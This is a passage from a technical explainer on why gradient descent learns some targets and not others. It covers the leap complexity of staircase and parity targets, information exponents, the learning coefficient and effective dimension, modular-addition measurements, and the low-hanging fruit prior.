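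Another symmetric target, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, was also not learned in a simulation of the limiting dynamics. Changing the weights of x₂ and x₃ to 0.99 and 1.01 made it learnable. So the exceptions are rare among random targets, but may not be rare among targets people care about. For example, a majority vote over three bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, treats all its bits alike. Symmetry doesn't always prevent learning, and Abbe and colleagues did not fully characterise when it does.

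The proof for random weights trains the two layers separately and uses a polynomial activation function of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits. For plain staircases such as the three-bit example, the result holds for all nonzero weights, and the conditions on the activation function are much milder.

### The leap

The merged staircase gives a yes-or-no answer for one budget of examples. *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* (Misiakiewicz, 2025) describes a simpler learner that helps show how much harder a missing step makes learning. This learner searches for the relevant bits by measuring correlations. It keeps a list of the bits found so far and tests products that combine any of these with one new bit. When no such product correlates with the label, it tries two new bits at a time, then three, and so on.

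With 100 input bits, the search finds x₁ in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ after at most 100 tests, then x₂ among the remaining 99 bits and x₃ among the remaining 98. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, it may have to test all 161,700 triples.

The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new bits that this search has to find at once. Equivalently, it is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the target's terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced the definition. Merged staircases are the targets with leap 1.

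The terms of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ can be added in two orders. Starting with x₁ adds one new bit and then three, while starting with the long product adds all four at once. The leap is the largest step in the better order, which is 3. Including a third term, x₂x₃x₄x₅, would leave the leap at 3, because adding it last brings in only one new bit, x₅.

Their main conjecture is that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, and at least about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step takes time proportional to d for every neuron, so the total time grows as d^leap, and at least as d². For 100 inputs, without constants and logarithms, this gives:

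| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 million | 100 million |

A learner with fixed features, such as a kernel method, does not benefit from the intermediate steps. It needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, for every target in the table.

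The 2022 paper had trained networks on the two middle targets with d = 100. SGD got past the gap after about d² examples, or 10,000, for the target of leap 2, and after about d^2.7, or 250,000, for the target of leap 3. Both numbers are far above those in the table, and experiments at a single dimension can't distinguish a large constant from a larger exponent. But the experiments do confirm that the leap-3 target is harder. They also show that the "necessary" condition is necessary only when the number of training examples grows in proportion to d. In a network of finite size, the starting weights are small but not zero, so SGD eventually gets past the gap.

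### What is proved

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth whose initial weights have no preferred direction, with inputs made of random bits or independent Gaussian numbers. As with merged staircases, it allows exceptions for special values of the terms' coefficients. It assumes squared loss and training that uses each example once. Reusing examples or changing the loss can lower the exponents.

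The 2023 theorem is narrower. It covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, where the first layer is trained before the second and its weights are projected back within bounds after each step. Each term of the target must contain the one before and add at least two to the degree. Then the first layer finds all the relevant inputs in about d^(leap − 1) steps. For sums of plain products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, Abbe and colleagues also proved that the second layer then fits the target. They needed the projections only for the proof and trained networks without them in their experiments.

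Lower bounds also support the conjecture. For random bits, a learner that can access only noisy correlations needs on the order of d^leap queries. For Gaussian inputs, the proved bound is only d^(leap/2). Misiakiewicz gives a version of the lower bound for gradient descent with noise added to each step, and it holds for any network architecture.

The proof compares a training run on the real target with one on only the terms that the learner can reach with smaller leaps. Their gradients differ only through the network's correlation with the missing terms. The square of this correlation, averaged over all possible positions of the undiscovered bits, is at most about 1/d^leap. The noise hides such a small difference, so the two runs remain practically indistinguishable until the learner has taken enough steps. The number of steps needed depends on the noise level and the cap on the gradient,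 and is about d^leap if both are of order 1.

The parity theorem only shows that a learner can't make initial progress. This argument also covers later progress, because the comparison run has already learned every reachable term and the bound applies to learning the rest. Misiakiewicz applies it to x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ + x₁⋯x₁₀, whose terms add one, two, three and four new bits. Getting the error below 4, 3, 2 and 1 requires on the order of d, d², d³ and d⁴ steps respectively, again with noise and gradients of order 1.

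As with parity, the lower bounds don't strictly apply to SGD on single examples. A specially constructed network can match the bounds for noisy gradient descent by imitating the correlation search, but nobody has yet proved that standard networks match them in general.

### Plateaus and drops

If a target has several leaps, the loss should stay flat until SGD finds the next group of bits, then fall quickly. Abbe and colleagues observed this when they trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together on the target x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄ with 100 inputs. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, the next two in about d³ steps each and the last in about d⁴, as the conjecture predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. In five-layer networks trained on a target of leap 3, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400.

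During each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the slope almost vanishes although some directions still lead downhill. A rough calculation gives the length of the plateau. Suppose SGD has to find D bits at once, with D at least 3, and the weights on them all have the same size w, initially 1/√d. The slope on each weight is proportional to the product of the other D − 1 weights, or w^(D−1), so w grows very slowly at first and takes a time of about d^(D/2 − 1) to become large. The number of steps T times the step size must equal this time. Meanwhile, sampling noise moves each weight at random by about √T times the step size, and this has to stay below the starting size of 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if T is at least about d^(D−1), which is 10,000 steps for three bits and d = 100 inputs.

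During the plateau, the search barely lowers the loss until it is nearly complete. For a single product of D Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved that if training of the first layer stops slightly too early, no choice of second-layer weights gives a noticeably lower loss than outputting zero. This part of the result assumes a small network, with at most about log d neurons.

The theory of the full sequence is incomplete. With a constant step size small enough for the largest leap, the theorem predicts that smaller leaps take longer than they do in practice. For a leap of 2 in a target whose largest leap is 4, it gives about d² steps, whereas the conjecture gives about d. Changing the step size between stages closes this gap in the proof, but only if the leaps get larger as training proceeds. Nobody has proved why ordinary training seems to need no such adjustment.

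### Gaussian inputs and the information exponent

When the inputs are Gaussian numbers instead of bits, *Hermite polynomials* replace the simple products. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, so when the target is written as a sum of them, each term again contributes separately to the loss. The leap now counts each new input as many times as its degree, so z₁³ − 3z₁ has a leap of 3, the same as z₁z₂z₃, although it involves only one input.

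The simplest case is a *single-index* target, which depends on the input only through its component z along one hidden direction. Its *information exponent* is the degree of the lowest non-constant Hermite polynomial in its sum. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced the term and showed how it determines the number of steps SGD needs. SGD takes about d steps for an exponent of 1, d times a logarithmic factor for 2, and d^(k−1), up to logarithms, for any larger exponent k. Larger exponents take longer because a random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the hidden one, and the initial slope towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1.

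A small change to a target can greatly change its information exponent. The cube z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so its exponent is 1, and SGD needs on the order of 100 steps for 100 inputs. Subtracting the linear term 3z raises the exponent to 3 and increases the number of steps to about 10,000. Abbe and colleagues saw the same contrast in a five-layer network with 500 inputs. The network got stuck on a plateau when trained on z³ − 3z, but not when they added a linear term to the target.

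Unlike the information exponent, which describes only the start of training, the leap covers the entire run. For Gaussian inputs, the leap depends on the choice of axes. In its original coordinates, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has a leap of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees to u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 turns the target into √2·u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2. Because u₂ appears only as a square, the target's leap is then 2. A Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so the original axes have no special status for the network. Abbe and colleagues therefore argue that the largest leap over all rotations determines the training time.

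### Stages without small starting weights

Many of these proofs assume that the network's output is negligible early in training, usually because some or all of the weights start very small. Each neuron then responds only to the target and grows independently of the others. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that learning in stages also occurs without this assumption for at least one family of targets.

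Their targets are sums of r copies of the same function, such as the absolute value, each applied to the input's component along a different hidden direction. The directions are perpendicular, and the inputs are Gaussian. The weights start at their usual size, so the neurons affect one another through their shared output from the beginning. The loss still falls in the order of the Hermite polynomials. The network first fits the target's average value, then finds the r-dimensional space that contains the hidden directions, and finally identifies the individual directions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these stages end at about 1/r, 1 and r in the proof's units of training time.

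After the first stage, the parts do not grow independently. The average squared size of the neurons' weight vectors is nearly fixed, so one part can grow only if another shrinks. In the second stage, weight moves from irrelevant directions into the relevant space. In the third, it moves from neurons that point between the hidden directions to those closest to one of them. In both stages, the growing and shrinking parts share most of their growth rate, but the growing part has an advantage that decreases as it approaches its target size. Weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, keeps the growing part slightly below that size, so the advantage never disappears and the shrinking part decays exponentially rather than in proportion to 1/time.

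The theorem applies only when the function is even and the number of hidden directions is between roughly (log d)² and (log d)³. It also requires slightly more than d³ examples, a number Zhou and colleagues do not regard as optimal, and its proof modifies the training rule during one short interval. But unmodified gradient descent went through the same stages in an experiment with 100 inputs, 20 hidden directions, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples.

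The result fits the quantitative reading of Vaintrob's claim better than the structural one. At the end of the second stage, the network as a whole has learned the relevant space, but most neurons still point in mixed directions within it. No circuit yet corresponds to any one of the functions that make up the target. The size of a drop in the loss also doesn't indicate how much structure the network has learned. With the absolute value and 20 directions, a network that outputs zero has a half-squared loss of which about 127 units come from the average value, 3.2 from the relevant space and only 0.45 from the individual directions.

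### What the leap adds to the claim

Vaintrob's second condition was that each piece must be findable without exponential luck. The leap quantifies this condition. A piece is a group of new variables that the learner has to find together, and each variable beyond the second multiplies the training time by roughly d. SGD learns x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ even though the intermediate terms x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ are missing, so a target can be learnable even if some small refinements don't lower the loss. Missing terms slow training, but it becomes prohibitively slow only when many are missing in a row.

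If the number of relevant bits is fixed, every target has a bounded leap. If the conjecture is right, every such target is therefore learnable in polynomial time, and the claim excludes nothing. The claim excludes targets only when the leap grows with the number of inputs, as in long parities, but the formulas no longer apply there. For a parity over 50 of 100 bits, d^(leap − 1) would be 10⁹⁸, although there are only about 10³⁰ subsets to search.

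Each piece also reduces the loss only once its leap is complete. During a leap the loss barely falls, although the weights are moving towards the right bits, as happens when a network learns a sparse parity with no simpler terms.

The leap also measures only how hard it is to find the relevant variables, and combining them can be hard too. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target that sums many single bits, each with a different weight, plus one long product of some of those bits. Its leap is 1 because the single-bit terms reveal every relevant input, but the network still has to compute a long parity of known bits, which may be hard for standard training. A milder version of this problem appeared in an experiment with 50 Gaussian inputs and the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. A two-layer network quickly found the three relevant inputs but had trouble fitting the products, which a five-layer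 network fitted faster.

The leap depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the target. The theorems assume independent inputs that are either fair random bits or standard Gaussian numbers. If each bit is instead +1 three quarters of the time, its average is 1/2, and it can be written as 1/2 plus a deviation u. The parity x₁x₂x₃ then becomes (1/2 + u₁)(1/2 + u₂)(1/2 + u₃), which expands to include u₁/4, u₁u₂/2 and every other shorter product. *The staircase property* uses this expansion to show that parities of biased bits are staircases. Inputs such as images and text are neither independent nor balanced, so the leap of a task under idealised inputs may be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn from real data.

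## Effective dimension as a measure of how hard a piece is to find

Vaintrob's plan to tie "findable" to effective dimension is based on an argument about guessing. Suppose a solution consists of two circuits, each needing ten correct weights. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that training is more likely to find this solution than an equally good one that needs twenty weights to be correct together, because guessing ten weights twice is exponentially easier than guessing twenty at once.

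If each weight lies between −1 and 1 and has to land within 0.1 of its correct value, one guess in ten succeeds. Ten weights then take about 10¹⁰ guesses, so finding the two circuits one after the other takes about 2×10¹⁰. Finding all twenty weights together takes about 10²⁰. At a billion guesses per second, the first search takes about twenty seconds and the second about three thousand years.

The saving is only possible if the loss falls when the first circuit is right, since otherwise the learner has no basis for choosing which guess to keep. So whether a piece can be found depends partly on whether it reduces the loss. The same is true of smaller pieces, so if each of the twenty weights lowered the loss on its own, about 200 guesses would be enough.

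### The learning coefficient

A more exact version of the argument uses volumes. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. Random guessing takes about 1/V(ε) tries. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors of ten weights, it is below ε whenever the weights are within √ε of the solution, so V(ε) shrinks in proportion to (√ε)¹⁰, or ε⁵. For ε = 0.01, this again gives 10¹⁰ tries for ten weights and 10²⁰ for twenty, ignoring constants. For weights between −1 and 1, the constants raise these numbers to about 4×10¹² and 4×10²⁷, which widens the gap.

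The exponent, here 5, is the *learning coefficient* λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. For small ε, the general formula is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. If m is 1, the logarithm disappears. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the surroundings of a single solution. They also give an interpretation in bits. Halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the error.

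An ordinary constraint, which penalises the squared error of one weight, adds 1/2 to λ, so the effective dimension is 2λ. This equals the number of weights in a model where every weight matters separately, but it is often much lower in a neural network because many changes to the weights leave the output the same.

The losses a² + b² and a²b² show the difference. The first is zero only if both weights are zero, while the second is zero if either is. A tiny network with output a·b·x that should always output zero has a loss of the second kind. With both weights between −1 and 1, these are the shares of settings with a loss below ε:

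| ε | Loss a² + b² | Loss a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the share for a² + b² also falls by a factor of 100, so λ = 1 and the effective dimension is 2. The share for a²b² falls by a factor of about 6 and then 7, and this factor slowly approaches 10, so λ = 1/2 and the effective dimension is 1. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that for a product of powers like this, λ is one divided by the largest exponent, so a²b⁴ has a λ of 1/4. Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry to bring much more complicated losses into this form.

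Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises near the trained weights. They start at those weights and add random noise at each step, while the gradient and a weak pull towards the starting point keep the weights nearby. With n training examples, λ is roughly n/log n times the average rise in loss. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose exact λ is known from theory. The estimates matched the theory for networks of up to 100 million weights.

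The coefficient λ describes a particular solution, so the same target can have different values of λ. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to solutions with lower λ, even though most runs ended with almost no training loss.

### Bits per halving of the error

In posts from late January 2025, Vaintrob interpreted λ as a solution's complexity per halving of the loss. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, V(ε) = ε^λ, so λ equals log(1/V) divided by log(1/ε). The numerator is the number of bits needed to specify the weights, and the denominator is the number of times the loss has halved. Vaintrob applied this ratio to individual circuits. *The generalization phase diagram*, from the same series, had introduced the idea with French verbs. A program with little memory should keep the rule for regular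 verbs and drop the memorised forms of an irregular one, because the rule gets more answers right per line of code.

A more efficient circuit can still be harder to find. Suppose circuit A takes 30 bits to specify and halves the loss ten times, while circuit B takes 8 bits and halves it twice. A is more efficient because it uses 3 bits per halving and B uses 4. But finding A by guessing takes about a billion tries, while finding B takes only 256.

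Vaintrob also made this distinction, arguing that adding noise to a finished network should destroy the least efficient circuits first, but that the order in which training finds circuits depends much more on their complexity. The guessing argument therefore depends on the total number of bits a circuit requires, which λ gives only when combined with how much the circuit lowers the loss.

### Measurements on modular addition

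Modular addition is a good test because people know which circuits networks use for it. The network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. It can memorise the table of p² answers one entry at a time, or learn circuits that work for every pair.

Memorising an entry takes a number of bits that hardly grows with p but corrects only one answer in p², so memorisation needs on the order of p² bits per unit of log error. A general circuit takes on the order of p bits and improves every answer, so it needs on the order of p bits per unit of log error. This predicts that λ grows linearly with p for networks that generalise and quadratically for networks that memorise.

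Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob found this pattern in 2023. For networks that had learned modular addition, their estimates of λ grew almost linearly with p and were within a factor of two of the theoretical value. They also trained networks on tables of random answers, which can only be memorised. For these networks, λ grew roughly quadratically with p, and for p up to 25 it almost equalled the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the networks had trouble memorising completely. In the modular addition runs with the largest prime, networks learned between four and seven general circuits, but their λ values were within about 10% of one another.

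Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact formulas for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. For a typical solution that generalises, λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units. Their experiments confirmed that λ grows linearly with both p and K, whereas in the earlier result larger networks had only slightly higher λ. If wider networks contained the small solution plus unused units, λ would not grow with width. So the same function, learned equally well, can have very different effective dimensions in different networks.

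The formulas don't show that generalising solutions have a lower λ than memorising ones. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the generalising formula gives about 81,000, while the upper bound for memorising is pK/2, or about 27,000. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorising analysis freezes the first layer and counts only the weights of the second. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ is lower if a trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, though the network would have to use less than about a third of its units to bring λ below 27,000. Their training runs are better evidence for the ranking. Over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as they began to generalise.

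The memorising solution has the higher λ but comes first, because training can learn a table one entry at a time instead of having to guess the whole solution. For p = 53, ignoring constants, a general circuit is about 53 times as efficient as a memorised entry but also about 53 times as large. Vaintrob's rule that training finds small circuits first therefore gives the right order.

However, the general circuit is much easier to find than the guessing argument implies. Even with only one constraint for each of the 53 numbers, guessing them all to within a tenth would take about 10⁵³ tries. Gradient descent finds such circuits in an ordinary training run, so the loss must have a useful slope while the circuit is still incomplete.

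### The value depends on the permitted error

The learning coefficient is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a learner with finite data can't distinguish arbitrarily small differences in loss. In the loss a² + 0.0001·b², with both weights between −1 and 1, the second term is never more than 0.0001. If the permitted error ε is 0.01, b hardly matters and the effective dimension is about 1. It rises to 2 only when ε is far below 0.0001.

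In Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), the same effect appears in a network with 256 weights, one input, and 128 hidden units with smooth tanh activations. The target is always zero. Setting all 128 output weights to zero solves the task whatever the other 128 weights are, and λ is 64 in the limit of infinite data. Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials to see how λ approaches this limit. The higher polynomials contribute so little that n examples can reveal only about the first (log n)². The measured λ should therefore grow with the square of log n, and the results of a sampling experiment were consistent with this. Vaintrob estimates that reaching 64 would take more data than the size of the visible universe.

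When a loss has exact degeneracies, a tiny change to it can also alter the limit. Adding 0.00000001·(a² + b²) to a²b² hardly changes the volume at ε = 0.01, but it doubles λ from 1/2 to 1, because the new term dominates very close to zero. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that realistic networks always contain small imperfections of this kind. For example, the singular values of their weight matrices tend to fall off gradually, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that are effectively zero.

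Vaintrob objects to treating the estimated λ as a fixed geometric property of a realistic network, but still considers it useful as a measurement at a particular scale of error. Vaintrob also accepts the geometric theory in some cases, including linear networks and shallow networks with squared units, like those of Cullen and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes λ as a measure of effective local complexity, which is reasonable if one also states the scale.

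For the guessing argument, the volume at a realistic error matters more than the exponent in the limit of zero error. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates such volumes directly. The volume's dependence on the error makes Vaintrob's claim about findable pieces more plausible, because a rough version of a circuit may need to satisfy far fewer constraints than the finished one. If the rough version already lowers the loss, training can find it first and refine it later.

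### Counting curved directions and random subspaces

An older measure of effective dimension counts the large eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the loss is quadratic, each curved direction is one constraint, so the count equals 2λ.

In other cases the count can be badly wrong. At the point where both weights are zero, the loss a²b² has no curvature in any direction, so its effective dimension would be zero. *DSLT 1* calls such a result ridiculous, since it would mean that the weights don't affect the loss. Curvature also depends on how one parameterizes the network. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing those out of it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes some curvatures by a factor of 100. Lau and colleagues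 proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables.

Another problem is deciding which eigenvalues count as large. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, describe earlier findings that classifiers have exactly as many strongly curved directions as classes, and that gradients mostly lie within those directions. By that count, an easy two-class task and a hard one would both have an effective dimension of 2. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* uses a looser count and puts the effective dimension of recognising handwritten digits at around 100, rather than the ten given by counting classes.

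Cullen and colleagues compared λ with the total curvature, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two rose and fell together until the networks had generalised. After that, λ continued to fall while the total curvature started to rise, so the solution was becoming both simpler and more sharply curved.

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed a measure based on training. They fixed the starting weights, chose a random k-dimensional subspace through that point, and let gradient descent move only within it. The effective dimension is the smallest k at which training reaches nearly full performance. For example, with three weights, two constraints leave a line of solutions. A random line almost always misses that line, but a random plane almost always crosses it, so the smallest k is 2.

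The result may also depend on where training starts. In *The Goldilocks zone*, Fort and Scherlis (2018) examined random low-dimensional slices of the loss and found unusually strong upward curvature within a certain range of distances from the origin. Changing the size of the starting weights could therefore change the k that training needs.

This measure comes closest to what Vaintrob means by findable because it includes a real search. But it can't explain why some targets are unlearnable. Training on a long parity fails even with all the weights available, so no value of k works. The measure can therefore only compare targets that gradient descent can already learn.

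Some direct evidence supports the claim that effective dimension predicts learning speed. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* combined handwritten digits with patterns, so that a network could get the label from either. Both tasks had an effective dimension of around 100, and the network learned them at similar rates. This is consistent with the claim, but it is only one pair of tasks, and their dimensions were matched only to within an order of magnitude. A stronger test would use tasks with very different dimensions and check whether the learning times differ as predicted.

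### A large easy target and a small hard one

Linear regression with 1,000 weights has a high effective dimension but is easy to learn. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. The half-squared loss is then half the sum of the squared weight errors, so λ is 500 and the effective dimension is 1,000. Guessing every weight to within a tenth of its range would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reduces every weight's error by 10% at each step, so less than 1% of the original error remains after 44 steps.

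This works because each weight lowers the loss separately. If the inputs are correlated, rotating the axes makes the loss a sum of separate terms again. The same applies to any network that stays so close to its starting weights that its output is nearly linear in them. Cullen and colleagues proved that λ is then half the number of independent directions that affect the output.

Regression can still be slow when the weights have very different curvatures, which λ doesn't measure. If one of two weights has 10,000 times the curvature of the other, gradient descent takes tens of thousands of steps to reduce both errors below 1%. If the curvatures are equal, a few steps are enough, even though λ is 1 in both cases.

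Subset parity is the opposite case. A secret subset of 100 positions takes only 100 bits to specify, while 1,000 regression weights, each accurate to a tenth of its range, take about 3,300 bits. Yet gradient descent on noisy averages can't learn the parity. According to comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* (2026), a Bayesian learner can learn the parity of 1,000 bits, whose circuit has roughly 2,000 logic gates, because it doesn't have to reach a solution step by step.

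The guessing argument is about right for parity, where gradient descent does little better than trying subsets one by one, but for regression it is wrong by a factor with nearly a thousand digits. Effective dimension therefore measures how hard a solution is to find only when all the constraints must be met before the loss falls. If some constraints lower the loss on their own, the difficulty depends instead on the size of the largest group that must be found together.

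Two losses with the same λ make this clearer. Both have 100 weights, and the best value of every weight is zero:

- L₁ = w₁² + … + w₁₀₀²
- L₂ = 1 − exp(−(w₁² + … + w₁₀₀²))

Near zero, L₁ and L₂ are almost identical, so the learning coefficient λ is 50 for both. But if every weight starts at +1 or −1, the slope of L₁ has a length of 20, while the slope of L₂ is shorter than 10⁻⁴² because L₂ is almost flat except near zero. The slope of L₂ still points exactly towards the minimum, but any realistic noise would hide it. The learning coefficient describes only the shape of the loss near the minimum, so it doesn't measure how hard the minimum is to reach.

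### Defining an indivisible piece

If effective dimension applies only to pieces that can't be divided further, the claim risks becoming circular. If a network easily learns a circuit with 1,000 constraints, a defender can say that the circuit must have been divisible. If the network fails on a circuit with 100 constraints, the defender can say that this one must have been indivisible. Unless we can tell whether a circuit is divisible without training the network on it, no result could count against the claim.

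One possible definition uses only the loss. A group of constraints is divisible if, starting from the learner's current weights, satisfying some of them and leaving the rest as they are lowers the loss by at least the smallest amount the learner can detect. In L₁, each weight is a separate piece. In L₂, with every weight starting at ±1, satisfying all but j constraints leaves a loss of 1 − e^(−j). If the smallest detectable fall is 0.001, j can be at most 6, so the learner has to get 94 weights right at once. It can then get the other six right one at a time. This definition correctly distinguishes two losses that have the same λ, and it can be applied without running gradient descent.

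The leap also depends only on the target and the input distribution, not on training. It correctly ranks regression, which involves one new variable at a time, as easy and long parities as hard.

Both definitions have limits. The smallest detectable fall in loss depends on the batch size and the noise, so a piece may be indivisible for one training procedure but not for another. The definition based on the loss also needs a list of constraints, which a network's weights don't provide. A different choice of coordinates, or a different algorithm for the same function, may split a piece that seemed indivisible. A small indivisible piece can still be hard to learn. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* concedes that the number of weights in an indivisible circuit doesn't determine how easy it is to learn, because the shape of the surrounding loss matters too.

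Proving that a piece is indivisible requires ruling out every possible partial solution. This is feasible for parity because different parities are uncorrelated. Nobody has a comparable argument for recognising images or predicting text. For those tasks, people usually infer indivisibility from a sudden drop in the loss during training, but that drop is what indivisibility is supposed to explain.

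## The low-hanging fruit prior: which solutions step-by-step learning favours

If training can only add pieces that lower the loss, this limits which targets it can learn and should also affect which solution it reaches when several fit the data. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023), Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) hypothesised that training repeatedly takes the easiest available reduction in loss. It would therefore tend to end with several shallow circuits working together, rather than a simpler algorithm that would also work but that training can't learn in parts.

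Their example compares two solutions that reach the same final loss. One is a pair of ten-weight circuits, each useful on its own, and the other is a single indivisible circuit of fifteen weights. The pair is more complex, with twenty weights to get right. But if one guess in ten succeeds for each weight, the guessing argument implies that finding the single circuit takes 10¹⁵ guesses, about 50,000 times as many as finding the pair one circuit at a time.

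Vaintrob and Panickssery picture training as a search through valleys in the loss landscape, where each valley corresponds to one working circuit. Once training enters a valley, it usually moves along it to a point where a second valley crosses, so the network keeps its old circuit while it forms a new one. A network that runs out of spare weights may overwrite an old circuit, but in their small models the large circuits mostly survived. Refining an existing strategy is also easier than starting again, so a clumsy early solution can persist.

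The word "prior" is used loosely here. Strictly, a prior gives every solution a probability before any data arrive, and Vaintrob and Panickssery offered no formula for one. How easy a circuit is to learn depends on which circuits the network already has.

### Short programs, fast programs and learnable programs

The usual formal version of a preference for simplicity is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The main alternative is a speed prior, but that name refers to two different priors. One penalises running time so mildly that it differs from the Solomonoff prior only for extremely slow programs. The other penalises depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Vaintrob and Panickssery consider their hypothesis close to the depth version because both favour many circuits running in parallel.

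Three examples show how the preferences come apart:

| Solution | Short? | Shallow? | Learnable in steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 50 secret bits out of 100 | yes | yes | no |
| Table of 10,000 unrelated answers | no | yes | yes |
| Chain of ten small circuits, each lowering the loss when added | yes | no | yes |

Parity needs only one hidden layer, so neither its length nor its depth explains why training fails to find it.

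The chain shows how shallow steps can produce a deep computation. Once a network has some useful circuits, a new circuit can take their outputs as its inputs. Each new circuit adds only one step, but after ten such additions the computation is ten steps deep. Every addition has to lower the loss when it is made, so training can't build nine steps that only become useful once the tenth is added. Vaintrob and Panickssery therefore expected training to favour parallel, modular solutions, but did not think this put a fixed limit on what networks can do.

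### Digits and patterns with the same label

The hypothesis predicts that a network with two about equally complex ways to solve a task will at least partly learn both. An experiment tested this by combining handwritten digits with small patterns that carried the same label, from 0 to 9. The two tasks had similar effective dimensions, and the network learned both, though the digit part seemed more stable.

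Vaintrob and Panickssery confirmed that the network contained two circuits by moving its weights in directions that preserved one and disabled the other. Moving in the digit direction hardly affected the network's performance on digits but ruined it on patterns. The loss on the combined images also rose, to about a tenth of the disabled circuit's loss. They had expected to find a direction that left the combined loss unchanged, since the remaining circuit could still predict the label.

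A toy calculation explains the rise. Suppose each circuit is certain and right on 90% of images and guesses among the ten labels on the rest. *Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so it is zero for a certain, correct answer and ln 10, or about 2.3, for a guess among ten. One circuit alone has a loss of 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23. If the circuits guess on images independently of each other, both guess on only 1% of images. The network adds their *logits*, the scores that it converts into probabilities, so a certain circuit outweighs a guessing one. The combined loss is therefore 0.01 × 2.3 = 0.023.

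A network with neither circuit has a loss of 2.3, so the first circuit lowers it by 2.07 and the second by only 0.21. Learning the second still helps, but only about a tenth as much. If the same images were hard for both circuits, the second would not reduce the loss further.

In a later post, *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob extended this reasoning to more circuits. Adding logits multiplies odds, so if independent circuits each give the right answer odds of 100 to 1, two together have an error of about 1 in 10,000 and three of about 1 in a million. Vaintrob warned that this is not even a soft law, because it breaks down as soon as the network or the definition of its features becomes at all complicated. The post also describes how training can stop adding circuits. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can lower its loss further just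 by scaling up all its logits. This is easy to do, and it eventually makes the gradient too small for another circuit to form. Penalising large weights discourages this scaling.

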